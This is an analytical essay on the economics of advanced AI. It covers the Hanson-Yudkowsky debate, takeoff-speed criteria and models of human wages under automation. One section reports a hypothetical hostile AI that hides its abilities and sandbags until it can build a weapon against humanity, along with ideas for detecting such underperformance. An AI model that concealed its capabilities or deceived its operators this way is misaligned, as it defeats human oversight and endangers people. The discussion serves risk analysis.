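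Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving AI calls for reasoning from causes rather than from past cases, since nobody has observed one. Someone could predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died, but someone who knew what the poison does to nerves and muscles could predict it before anybody had ever drunk it.

Experiments support Hanson's case for predicting from past examples. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture each step. Yudkowsky accepts the finding but notes that this year's shopping is very much like last year's. People can't agree on what to compare AI to. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and Hanson chose the arrival of farming and industry. Another participant in online discussions chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true.

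Yudkowsky asked which ideas, tested before human beings existed, would have let an observer foresee what human intelligence would do. Hanson conceded that some such observers might not have had enough evidence to predict this well. The concession is serious because the arrival of minds smarter than people could be a similar case. Hanson's rule is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts from untested theories, including Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't make an old relation trustworthy after its causes have changed.

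The two arguments therefore apply to different parts of Hanson's model. Well-tested economics supports his prediction that investors will keep copying workers as long as it is profitable, provided that someone owns the hardware and wants the profit. Yudkowsky's criticism is strong against the model's assumed pace of technological progress, because that pace depends directly on who does the research.

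### Kulveit on the choice of variables

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit revived the argument in February 2026 without relying on an intelligence explosion. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026), he says an economic model projects an extremely complicated world onto perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. In his view, the mathematics is usually right, but the hard thinking goes into choosing the numbers. So many models are possible that an economist with different intuitions could have found different mathematics and reached a different conclusion. Kulveit thinks most models of a world with human-level AI rest on choices that made sense for human economies, and that people who rely on these models end up more confused than if they had admitted they didn't know.

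One such choice is who consumes. In standard models, company profits go to people, who spend them. If AI systems owned capital and bought things for their own purposes, their spending would count as consumption too. If output rose tenfold and AI systems bought 95% of it, national income would boom while people had half as much as before. One commenter on the essay expected AI systems to consume very little, since they are cheap to run and anything they bought to become more productive would count as investment. But people would be no better off if AI systems reinvested everything and paid nothing out.

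Economists also usually assume that people's preferences are fixed and mostly self-interested. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AI systems to a five-year-old dealing with parents, who can often change what the child wants just by pointing out consequences or suggesting something new. The law protects children from some kinds of influence for this reason, and nobody would study an economy of young children by assuming that each child knows best. Another commenter replied that a persuasive AI would act like a very good advertiser, changing the information people have when they choose, so ordinary price theory would still apply. That theory might still predict what people buy, but it wouldn't justify the usual inference that their purchases make them better off.

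The division of inputs into capital and labour causes a different difficulty. A tractor makes a farmer more productive, but it decides very little and can't learn a new job. Nobody can double the number of farmers in a month. AI systems can multiply like tractors while deciding and learning like farmers, and they might be property, or own themselves. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, propose to divide the inputs differently:

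$$Y = F(X, S)$$

Production needs both hardware and software. Hardware, $X$, is everything that does physical work, including machines, computers and human muscle. Software, $S$, is the information that directs the work, whether it comes from people's thinking or from programs.

Jakub Growiec, a professor at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, recommended this framework in the comments on Kulveit's essay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies it to growth. In that paper, human thinking limits growth until automation is complete, after which growth depends on how fast the economy adds computing power and robots. Growth economists who keep capital and labour as their categories reach much the same conclusions, so the prediction that full automation would speed up growth doesn't seem to depend on which categories they use. But neither production function specifies whether AI systems own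 anything, which is the part of Kulveit's objection with the largest consequences for people.

Kulveit's strongest example is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a lawyer who earns 500 dollars an hour can type a document in one hour, while a typist needs two. The lawyer gains by hiring the typist at anything up to 250 dollars an hour, because typing the document personally would mean losing 500 dollars in fees. But if the lawyer is a program, and another copy costs one dollar an hour to run, that copy can type the document for a dollar, so the typist can earn at most 50 cents an hour. The principle still holds, but it no longer ensures that people can earn enough to live on.

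At wages that low, small costs determine whether anyone hires a person. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky pointed to the cost of training people, supervising them and checking their work. If AI systems think far faster than people do, waiting for a human answer may also cost more than the answer is worth. These costs count against economists who use comparative advantage to argue that human work will stay valuable, but not against Hanson or Korinek, whose models let investors add machine workers whenever that is profitable.

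### How many assumptions can fail?

Kulveit also considers an analysis that rests on ten crucial assumptions, each reflecting the usual view and each with a 60% chance of being right. The analysis then holds in only 0.6% of possible worlds, because $0.6^{10}$ is about 0.006. That figure is correct only if the assumptions are independent and the failure of any one would overturn the result.

| Ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right | Chance that the result survives |
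|---|---|
| Independent, and any failure overturns the result | 0.6% |
| Independent, and each failure has a one-in-four chance of overturning it | 35% |
| Dependent on a shared cause, and any failure overturns it | 30% |
| All right or all wrong together | 60% |

The 30% figure is based on an even chance that people keep control of AI systems and of their own institutions. If they do, each assumption has a 95% chance of being right, and if they don't, 25%. Each is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all of them are right is fifty times that in Kulveit's calculation. Dependence between assumptions can also lower the odds, to zero if two of them contradict each other. Kulveit notes that some economists assume both that anyone can replicate AI workers and that an AI worker's time stays scarce enough for comparative advantage to protect human pay.

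A commenter agreed that economists can easily write down rigorous but misguided models, but asked which published conclusions fail. The commenter thought forecasts of explosive growth, or of a shrinking labour share, would hold whether or not AI systems consume or change people's preferences. Kulveit named Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He put the odds that their central assumptions hold at roughly one in a thousand and one in a hundred, respectively.

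Kulveit mostly endorsed a critique of Trammell's essay, and the commenter thought the critique's main points came down to two: AI systems might not do what people want, and law, markets and democracy might break down. The commenter thought Trammell should say he assumes neither will happen, but needn't list ten separate assumptions. By Kulveit's own arithmetic, an analysis that depends on two independent assumptions would have a 36% chance of holding.

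Kulveit didn't accept the shorter list. He imagined a rich philanthropist who sets up a foundation, run by AI systems, to advance science. It keeps its patents, reinvests its income and leaves people out of its decisions because they would be less reliable guardians. The AI systems do exactly what their founder asked and the law still holds, yet no one receives any of the income. If such foundations held enough capital, people could own almost nothing without any AI having disobeyed. The example shows that "AI systems do what people want" is too vague to serve as one assumption, because it doesn't specify which people, or whether they can change their minds later.

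Growiec, who largely agreed with Kulveit, blamed academic publishing for part of the problem. He argued that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors avoid risk, so economists can publish a small change to an accepted model far more easily than a challenge to its foundations. If he is right, agreement among published models is weaker evidence than it looks, and Hanson's appeal to decades of testing is weaker too, since some familiar concepts may have survived because reviewers were used to them.

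Another commenter, with a master's degree in economics, shared Kulveit's criticisms but asked why anyone should care. The commenter argued that economics exists to help people improve human lives, and that people would neither practise it nor be its subject in a world where AI systems hold property and easily reshape what people want. That argument might excuse economists from modelling such a world, but it doesn't justify applying their existing models to it.

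### Broader models or marked limits

Kulveit thinks economists can respond honestly by broadening their models or by narrowing their claims. Economists who broaden their models would follow a question even when it leads from property to government and then to military technology, and would give probabilities for the possible answers. The narrower option is to model one part of the economy and state clearly where the model stops applying. He objects to narrow work that reaches the public as a general forecast after summaries and short posts have dropped the assumptions.

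Broadening a model has a drawback that he doesn't discuss. Each added consideration brings its own assumptions, and his arithmetic applies to those too. Narrow models are easier to check, so most economists would do better to start with his second remedy, which is to state whether AI systems are agents, how they consume, whether they own capital, and what system of government would fit the economy in the model.

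Hanson does fairly well on these questions, and his book on ems answers most of them openly. Kulveit names Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids the mistakes he describes.

Hanson's models should be limited above all by worker ability, because they describe workers about as capable as people. Yudkowsky's objection gets stronger as AI systems move beyond that level. The models' practical value therefore depends on how much the economy changes before AI systems surpass human ability.

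## Does the economy change before superintelligence arrives?

A model of the pre-explosion economy is useful only if that economy lasts long enough for something to happen in it. Hanson says the em era would last only a year or two, and in a second exchange with Caplan on Econlib, he added that he could say little about what might come after. In a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he says that the transition would take about a decade, that the economy would then double every few months or faster, and that within another year or two it may move to an even faster kind of growth.

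### How long is a two-year era?

Two years may sound too short to need an economic theory, but that depends on what one counts.

| What one counts | How much fits into two calendar years |
|---|---|
| Doublings, if output doubles every month | 24, which would take 360 years at today's pace |
| Doublings, if output doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's 1998 model | 1.3 |
| Experience of a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human | 2,000 years |
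| AI training runs of three months each, one after another | 8 |

Hanson's predictions about wages and cities describe where markets settle once investors have finished adjusting. If factories can copy themselves in weeks, markets have plenty of time to settle in two years, so the predictions could still apply to a short em era. But people would have very little time to respond to them, since a human legislature might pass only one or two major laws in those two years.

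The em era would probably last longer if growth were slower. Hanson's hunting and farming modes lasted 8.9 and 7.6 doublings. If the em economy also ended after about eight, it would last eight months at one doubling a month, or twelve years at one doubling every 18 months. The full 24 doublings look unlikely on Earth. They would multiply output 17 million times, and if each unit of output kept needing the same amount of energy, then after roughly 12 doublings the economy would need all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

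Caplan doubts that an economy could double every month. He argues that such fast growth would meet an accelerating series of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources, and he calls a one-in-a-million chance that ems would cause it a generous estimate. Hanson replied that similar obstacles delayed farming and industry without preventing them. That answers the claim that such obstacles are permanent, but farmers and industrialists had centuries or decades to overcome theirs.

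### Why emulation might not last

An em economy could also end because someone in it invents something better than ems. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that emulation is not a stable state. If human researchers can design a human-level AI from scratch, emulated researchers can do it faster, so an em society will end up with such an AI unless it finds a way to stop the research permanently.

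Ems might also change without anyone designing a new kind of mind. Evolution improved brains by trying variations, and em owners could do the same, then copy any successful version onto all their hardware. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that nobody can safely improve one part of it, and Hanson assumes that nobody understands emulations well enough to redesign them. Trial and error doesn't require that understanding, so the workforce might not stay as human as Hanson expects.

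The length of the em era depends on how soon the ems would build other AI. AI research is about seventy years old, and researchers running a thousand times faster than humans could do seventy years of thinking in less than four weeks. But their computers would seem a thousand times slower to them, so a three-month training run would feel like 250 years. If AI research depends mostly on thought, the em era might last weeks. If it depends mostly on experiments and training, two years is plausible and could even be too short. The models of AI research depend on this same unsettled question about computing power.

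Salamon and Shulman thought the speed of ems could help make AI safe. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project had a similar lead and its ems ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand subjective years to make its next AI safe. This would lengthen the em era only if the leading project chose to wait.

There may never be an era of brain emulations. Emulation needs fast hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and Salamon points out that progress in all three also helps people build brain-like AI. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* remarked that machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading. If AI systems become the first workers that can be copied, the question is how long they work in the economy before an intelligence explosion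 begins.

### Christiano's criterion

In this debate, a "takeoff" is the passage from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the most widely used test of its speed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Growth would have to average 19% a year for four years before it reached 100% in a single year. The four years must end before the one year begins, because otherwise any four-year period containing a one-year doubling would automatically count.

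Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with faster scenarios. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries and "moderate" for one that lasts months or years. The research group AI Impacts lists both sets of definitions.

Christiano's main reason is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody usually builds it first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would still transform the economy. Investors would also fund the worse version. If a company could raise money for an AI able to take over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier for an AI that only transformed the world, and made enormous profits in those six months.

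A simple calculation shows how fast AI output can grow before the prediction fails. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI adds output that multiplies by the same factor every year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | World output when it first starts to double in a year | Rise over the four years before | Christiano's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 300 | 2.9 times | met |
| 3 times | 200 | 2.0 times | borderline |
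| 5 times | 133 | 1.3 times | not met |
| 10 times | 113 | 1.1 times | not met |

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) came close to this point in their written discussion. Christiano suggested asking how long AI takes to become twice as useful after it does about as much as people in some field. He expected around a year, which easily meets the criterion. He saw no reason for AI to overtake people while its usefulness was doubling every ten seconds, since it would already have overtaken them when it was improving about as fast as they were.

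The calculation assumes that AI and human output add up. If some human tasks are weak links, AI could contribute little until it took over the last of them, and then a great deal at once. Christiano expects that by the time people leave a process, they will be making modest improvements to it rather than holding it back. Growth theory partly supports this view, since automating half of all tasks could more than double output even with weak links, if workers could move to the remaining tasks. Output could therefore double long before full automation, as long as the other half took years to automate.

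The transition might take only a few years. In Tom Davidson's earlier model of takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, AI goes from 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The review compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still deadly. On this schedule, a four-year doubling of economic output would barely fit before the explosion.

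### Ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system within days as the first one-year doubling of economic output, in which case, he said, no four-year doubling would come before it.

Yudkowsky's first reason is that new technology reaches the economy slowly. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would save almost no time, because testing and approval take much longer. Governments could already raise output a great deal by allowing more housing and migration, but they don't, and he expects them to ban AI systems from building houses too. His second reason is that he expects the most advanced AI to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale.

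His other reason is that effects can jump even when their causes change smoothly. An hour before Fermi's reactor first sustained a chain reaction, it was close to sustaining one, but that did not make it a slightly weaker power source. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the brain machinery that people have, but much less than 10% of people's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a large unused ability. AI companies try hard to make their products useful, so they should leave fewer such abilities unused.

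That is a good reason not to rely on the chimpanzee comparison, but it doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution at least proves that some small changes to a mind produce very general abilities. Nobody knows whether AI researchers will find such a change before weaker systems have had time to spread through the economy.

An example from Astral Codex Ten shows how both men could be partly right. Suppose an AI's IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about it. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Capability rises as steadily as Christiano expects, but to anyone watching the economy, the change is sudden and unexpected.

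Christiano's argument is stronger for AI capability and AI companies' profits than for world output. A slightly worse AI may be very profitable in software and still take years to affect farming, construction and medicine. To double world output before better AI arrives, it has to get through all the delays Yudkowsky describes. Christiano also conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research until it was highly capable, and then one day changed their minds.

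### Hanson against a local explosion

Yudkowsky's scenario is most threatening if one project can pull ahead of everyone else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reprints a passage of *The Age of Em* in which Hanson calls this a local intelligence explosion. In it, a small team and its AI find a powerful new design, keep it secret, and within days or months become better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined. Hanson thinks this resembles the plot of a super-villain comic book.

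He lists fifteen arguments against it, which come down to three claims. AI systems have improved mainly through better hardware and many useful details, and only modestly through better overall design. People outdid other primates mostly by sharing culture, so a small difference in brains need not give one mind a huge advantage. And research is not so badly underfunded, or so dependent on a few geniuses, that one brilliant newcomer could outdo everyone.

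The passage is very compressed, and a reader complained to Muehlhauser that the works Hanson cites support his claims less strongly than he suggests. Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson also remarked that proposals for new AI architectures were becoming rare, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared a year later. His claim about hardware has held up better, since it fits the finding that algorithms improved faster at large scale than at small scale.

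Hanson's arguments work best against a team whose resources he calls "tiny on a global scale". A leading AI company in 2026 has thousands of researchers and some of the world's largest computing clusters, and it could start an intelligence explosion without a secret breakthrough. Rivals might be only months behind, which would spread the explosion across several companies but not slow it down. Hanson therefore gives good reasons to doubt that one small project will take over the world, but weaker reasons to expect the whole economy to change first.

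### An AI that hides its abilities

Economic indicators might also fail to show that superintelligence is approaching if an AI conceals its abilities. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a hostile AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could defeat humanity, its best strategy is to seem harmless for a year. During that year, the economy grows less than the AI's real abilities would allow, and then everything changes suddenly.

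Yudkowsky argues that the switch would be abrupt. An AI will do nothing suspicious until it is certain it can hide everything its actions mean, because its operators would catch it if it could hide only 95%. The operators might also stay silent if showing an impressive but incomplete ability would attract unwelcome attention.

In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson objected that an AI's superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice it becoming superintelligent. He added that businesses track their revenue closely and would quickly investigate if customers began to leave. Another commenter answered that companies catch faults mainly where they measure them, such as on payment pages, and have no good measure of dangerous abilities.

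Revenue is a poor way to detect an AI that is hiding its abilities, because its owner won't miss sales they never expected. Test scores would help more if engineers could forecast them from the computing power used to train a model, because a model that deliberately did badly would score below the forecast. Computing power is also harder to hide than skill, though in one of Yudkowsky's scenarios the AI steals it.

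Because of concealment, slow regulators and weak links, ordinary growth is weak evidence that superintelligence is far away. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* goes further, calling GDP overrated for dating the arrival of powerful AI or measuring the speed of takeoff. It cites a definition by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that avoids part of the problem. Cotra counts AI as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming people used it wherever it was profitable. Software sitting unused in a laboratory could meet that definition years before it affected national income, but someone would have to estimate what it could do.

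### The odds in November 2026

Christiano now takes seriously a timeline in which his own criterion would probably fail. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an excerpt in which his main near-term worry is that AI is automating more and more of its own development. If the world economy grew by 3% a year from 2024 to 2026, it would have to grow by 83% in 2027 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of that year. The criterion could still hold if superintelligence took several years to raise output after it arrived.

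This is less of a reversal than it appears, because Christiano had already given a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance by 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Later in November, Patel brought together Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the paper on explosive growth and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about an explosion driven by software alone, which Erdil described as perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

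Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance within three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expected current weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data, to disappear quickly after that. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu gave a much later estimate, putting human-level AI about three decades away.

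On Kokotajlo's schedule, the pre-explosion period is nearly over, so growth models have little left to describe. Erdil thinks it will probably last more than a decade, long enough for wages, investment and whole industries to change. But he still gives up to a one-in-five chance that an explosion comes sooner, so a government that relied only on models of gradual growth would be ignoring a substantial risk.

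Some economists expect a third sequence, in which AI capabilities explode and the economy changes much later. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. They still consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4% to 5% is more reasonable. At that pace, output takes 14 to 18 years to double.

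Moll and Imas predict much the same economic data as Yudkowsky for the next few years, although he expects disaster and they expect long delays. Their argument is convincing for AI that has to work through existing firms and regulators, but less informative about an AI that could build its own factories or ignore the law.

### Which observations would favour each order

In 2021, Christiano expected that before AI transformed everything, annual spending on AI research would rise from about ten billion dollars to something like trillions, and AI revenues would probably reach trillions too. He also expected chip production to expand so fast that it raised the price of its inputs. Yudkowsky said this was nearly impossible under his own model. It is one of the few points on which the two made clearly different predictions about the period before superintelligence.

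| Observation | Order it favours | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows by about 19% a year for four years | Economy changes first | By the time anyone can confirm it, the explosion may be close |
| AI revenues reach trillions of dollars a year | Economy changes first | Most of the money could come from a few industries |
| AI research becomes several times faster while AI sales grow slowly | Superintelligence comes first | The speed-up may be temporary or confined to narrow capabilities |
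| A new model does far better than smaller versions predicted | Superintelligence comes first | Progress may look smooth on another measure |
| AI makes major discoveries while growth stays at 3% to 5% | Neither | Yudkowsky and Moll and Imas both expect it |

The last of these has already begun. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is among the most famous results in mathematics, but it adds almost nothing to GDP.

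The pace of AI research is probably the most useful indicator, because it can help distinguish Erdil's view from Kokotajlo's before national accounts can. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. If that rate rose severalfold while the supply of chips stayed about the same, that would be evidence for a software explosion before broad economic change. If AI took over most research work and the rate hardly changed, chips or experiments would probably be the bottleneck, and the wider economy would have more time to change first.

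The two debaters also made testable predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Such robots would be good evidence that automation was spreading to physical work, but they wouldn't rule out an explosion in AI research the year after.

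## Do copied workers drive pay down to the cost of running them?

Hanson predicts that competition would push the pay of emulations close to the cost of their hardware, power and cooling. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, describes the result as clans of billions or trillions of copies, most of them living near subsistence. This Malthusian prediction combines claims about pay, population size and living standards, and each needs its own assumptions.

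| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Pay falls to the cost of one more copy | Copies do the job as well as existing workers, and rival suppliers can add them freely |
| The number of copies grows until resources run short | Somebody gains from each extra copy, and nobody limits copying |
| Copies live at subsistence | Copies have needs, and no income besides their pay |

Any of these can hold without the others. If a copy of a good translator costs a dollar an hour to run, competition could push translators' pay down to that even if the world needs only ten thousand of them. A copy that earned a dollar an hour could still live well if it owned shares in the company that makes its chips.

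The claim that pay would fall to running costs is the hardest to reject. Hanson expects this if enough ems agree to copy themselves and don't organise to avoid competing. But one capable, willing em might be enough, because its copies could fill every opening. Similarly, Hanson argues in *The Future of Slavery* that if the law allowed slavery, a single enslaved em could supply a whole sector of slaves. An agreement among ems to hold out for better pay would also be fragile, because one defector's copies could replace all the others.

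A government could keep pay higher by setting a minimum wage for copies or limiting their number. The price of a copy's work also has to cover the cost of producing the original. If training cost a billion dollars and ten million copies found work, each would have to earn 100 dollars more than its running costs.

### Bostrom's conditions

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers worlds where no single agent takes control. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he assumes cheap substitutes for human workers that arrive rapidly, little regulation, and secure property rights. Under these assumptions, human wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live on. Capital earns nearly all the income, which is so large that a small fraction of it, given as charity or redistribution, could support people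 who own nothing.

Whether the number of minds keeps growing depends partly on who pays for a new one. Suppose 100 minds share an income of 1,000 units a year equally, and running a mind costs 1 unit a year. Each mind gets 10 units. If new minds also receive an equal share, a mind that copies itself once raises the combined income of itself and its copy from 10 to 19.8, while each of the others loses only 0.1. If that mind and its copies double in number every month and no other mind copies itself, income falls to 1 unit per mind within ten months, even for the 99 minds that never copied themselves.

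If makers must instead support new minds from their own resources, the family can grow to ten members with 1 unit each, and the other 99 minds keep their 10 units each.

This rule protects savings but not wages. If a copy can earn 3 units and costs 1 to run, its maker can spend the profit on another copy. Copying remains profitable until a new copy earns no more than 1.

The common pool could also be political. A commenter on the guide noted that many people want everyone to be able to vote and have children, but don't want anyone to be able to buy an election. Those wishes conflict if a rich mind can pay for a million copies of itself and each copy can vote.

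### Why human wages might rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As AI improves, machines can do more complex tasks. This pushes wages up by making production more efficient, but also pushes them down by crowding people into fewer tasks.

Let $\Phi$ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, with $K$ units of capital and $L$ workers. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output $Y$ and the wage $w$ are

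$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{\Phi^2}{K} + \frac{(1-\Phi)^2}{L}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{(1-\Phi)\,Y}{L}\right)^2$$

With ten units of capital for one worker, automation has these effects:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Human wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

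The wage more than quadruples and then falls back to where it started, although output never falls. Once machines can do about 91% of tasks, so little human-only work remains that people also take jobs machines can do. The formulas stop applying at that point, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

Investment, by contrast, can raise wages. When machines can do 80% of tasks, quadrupling capital raises the wage from 3.7 to 12.8, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. But when machines can do every task, the wage is 1 no matter how much capital there is.

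"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" simulates several versions of the race between automation and capital accumulation. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, as in Aghion and colleagues' case of steady growth, output and wages both keep growing. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains, wages collapse early and start to recover around year nine, when capital has caught up, so workers would need support for several years but not permanently.

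How far wages fall is less certain than the order of events. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds. Trammell, in a forum post on full automation and wages, argues that nothing justifies this final level. Economists can fit the model to today's economy in several ways, and each gives a different wage after full automation. Korinek and Suh's choices imply that a machine able to replace a person costs less than half a year's output per worker. If it cost much more, the wage could settle higher.

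### A small share of a large income

In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), the wage depends on computing power. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any job, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as live entertainment. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or becomes extremely valuable, but it can keep growing without more supplementary work.

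Restrepo shows that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If everyone has the same skills, and everything is a bottleneck, output becomes

$$Y = A\,(Q + cH)$$

where $Q$ is the amount of compute, $H$ is the number of people, $c$ is the compute needed to do one person's work, and $A$ is now the output from one unit of compute. A person saves the economy $c$ units of compute, so the wage is $A$ times $c$.

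Suppose there are 100 people and $A$ and $c$ both equal 1. People earn half of all income with 100 units of compute and 1% with 9,900 units, but their wage is the same in both cases.

People may keep some supplementary jobs, but these pay no more than the cost of replacing the worker with compute, because employers would automate any that paid more. In Restrepo's model, workers might therefore keep jobs in hotels and theatres while their pay stopped keeping up with economic growth.

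On Restrepo's figures, people's share could take a while to shrink. He puts the world's computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations per second, and the human brain's at between $10^{15}$ and $10^{18}$. If doing a person's work takes as much computation as a brain performs, the world would need 8,000 to 8 million times as much compute to match eight billion people. With compute doubling every ten months, that would take 11 to 19 years, though better algorithms could shorten the wait.

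Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. Workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If wages outside were lower, moving people into the zone would increase output, and a competitive economy would already have made any change that increases output.

The argument is valid under his assumptions, but it requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, or factories and railways while those are scarce, the zone has to outbid AI companies for them. The argument also applies only to workers as a group. When AI learns the last task that required a particular skill, pay for people with that skill can fall suddenly even as total wages rise.

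Trammell's post uses simple production functions to show why a low labour share need not mean a low wage. In the table below, labour supply stays at 1 while capital, which includes AI and robots, rises from 1 to 10,000.

| Output | Human wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| $(\sqrt{K}+\sqrt{L})^2$ | rises 50-fold | falls from 50% to 1% |
| $K+L$ | stays the same | falls from 50% to 0.01% |
| $\sqrt{K+L}$ | falls to one-seventieth | falls from 25% to 0.005% |

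In the top row, machines can produce everything without people, but people still make them somewhat more productive. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a similar prediction by the economist Tyler Cowen, that smart machines will always complement people and that those who work well with them will be rich enough to employ many others in personal service. In the middle row, machines and people are perfect substitutes. The bottom row adds decreasing returns to scale, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

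The labour share shrinks in all three economies, so that prediction is much safer than any prediction about the wage. Even a very cheap robot need not make people poor. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a copy that costs 100,000 dollars a year to run would cost about 600 dollars a year two years later. If AI could do only one occupation, the people in it would face ruin. But if it could do every job, including growing food and building houses, the things people buy would get cheaper too, unless land or some other scarce input kept their prices up.

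### Robots, tools and land

Trammell works out what determines the wage when robots can perfectly substitute for people and returns to scale are constant. Investors can buy robots or the equipment that people and robots use, and they divide their money so that robots and equipment earn the same return. If equipment earns a third of income, each worker ends up with equipment worth half the price of a robot.

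Suppose a worker today uses equipment worth 100,000 dollars. If a robot costs 200,000 dollars, wages don't change. If it costs 1 million dollars, investors keep adding equipment until each worker has 500,000 dollars' worth, and wages rise by 71%. If it costs 15,000 dollars, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for an AI worker, wages fall by 58%. Wages don't change if robots and equipment then get cheaper at the same rate, but they fall if robots get cheaper faster than equipment.

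Pay could fall further if production without people improves faster than the tools people use. Investors would then move capital out of those tools and into fully automated factories, so people would have less to work with. In Trammell's example, wages approach zero even though returns to scale are constant.

Limited land lowers wages slowly as the number of workers grows. If land and other natural resources earn 5% of income, and the elasticity of substitution between them and other inputs is one, a millionfold increase in both workers and capital halves the wage. Technology that doubled output from the same inputs would reverse that fall. If natural resources are harder to replace, their share of income rises and wages fall further.

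Korinek and Suh find a much stronger effect when they give a fixed resource a weight of 10%. In the slow-automation simulation, wages then peak after about ten years instead of rising forever. After 25 years, people earn no more than the machines that can replace them. But this simulation holds other technology constant, and Korinek and Suh also show that automating research would raise the returns to every input, including labour.

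Epoch AI argues that technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about $10^{129}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, a growing population of AI workers would compete with people for land and energy. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence because the workforce would shrink. With AI workers, wages could stay below that level if the AIs needed less energy than a person to do the same work.

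The article gives a one-in-three chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. It presents these as guesses and stresses that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. The 100-year forecast has stronger theoretical support, because a fixed supply of land must eventually become a constraint if AI workers keep multiplying. The 20-year forecast depends on whether AI workers multiply faster than factories and infrastructure, and whether new technology offsets the effect on wages.

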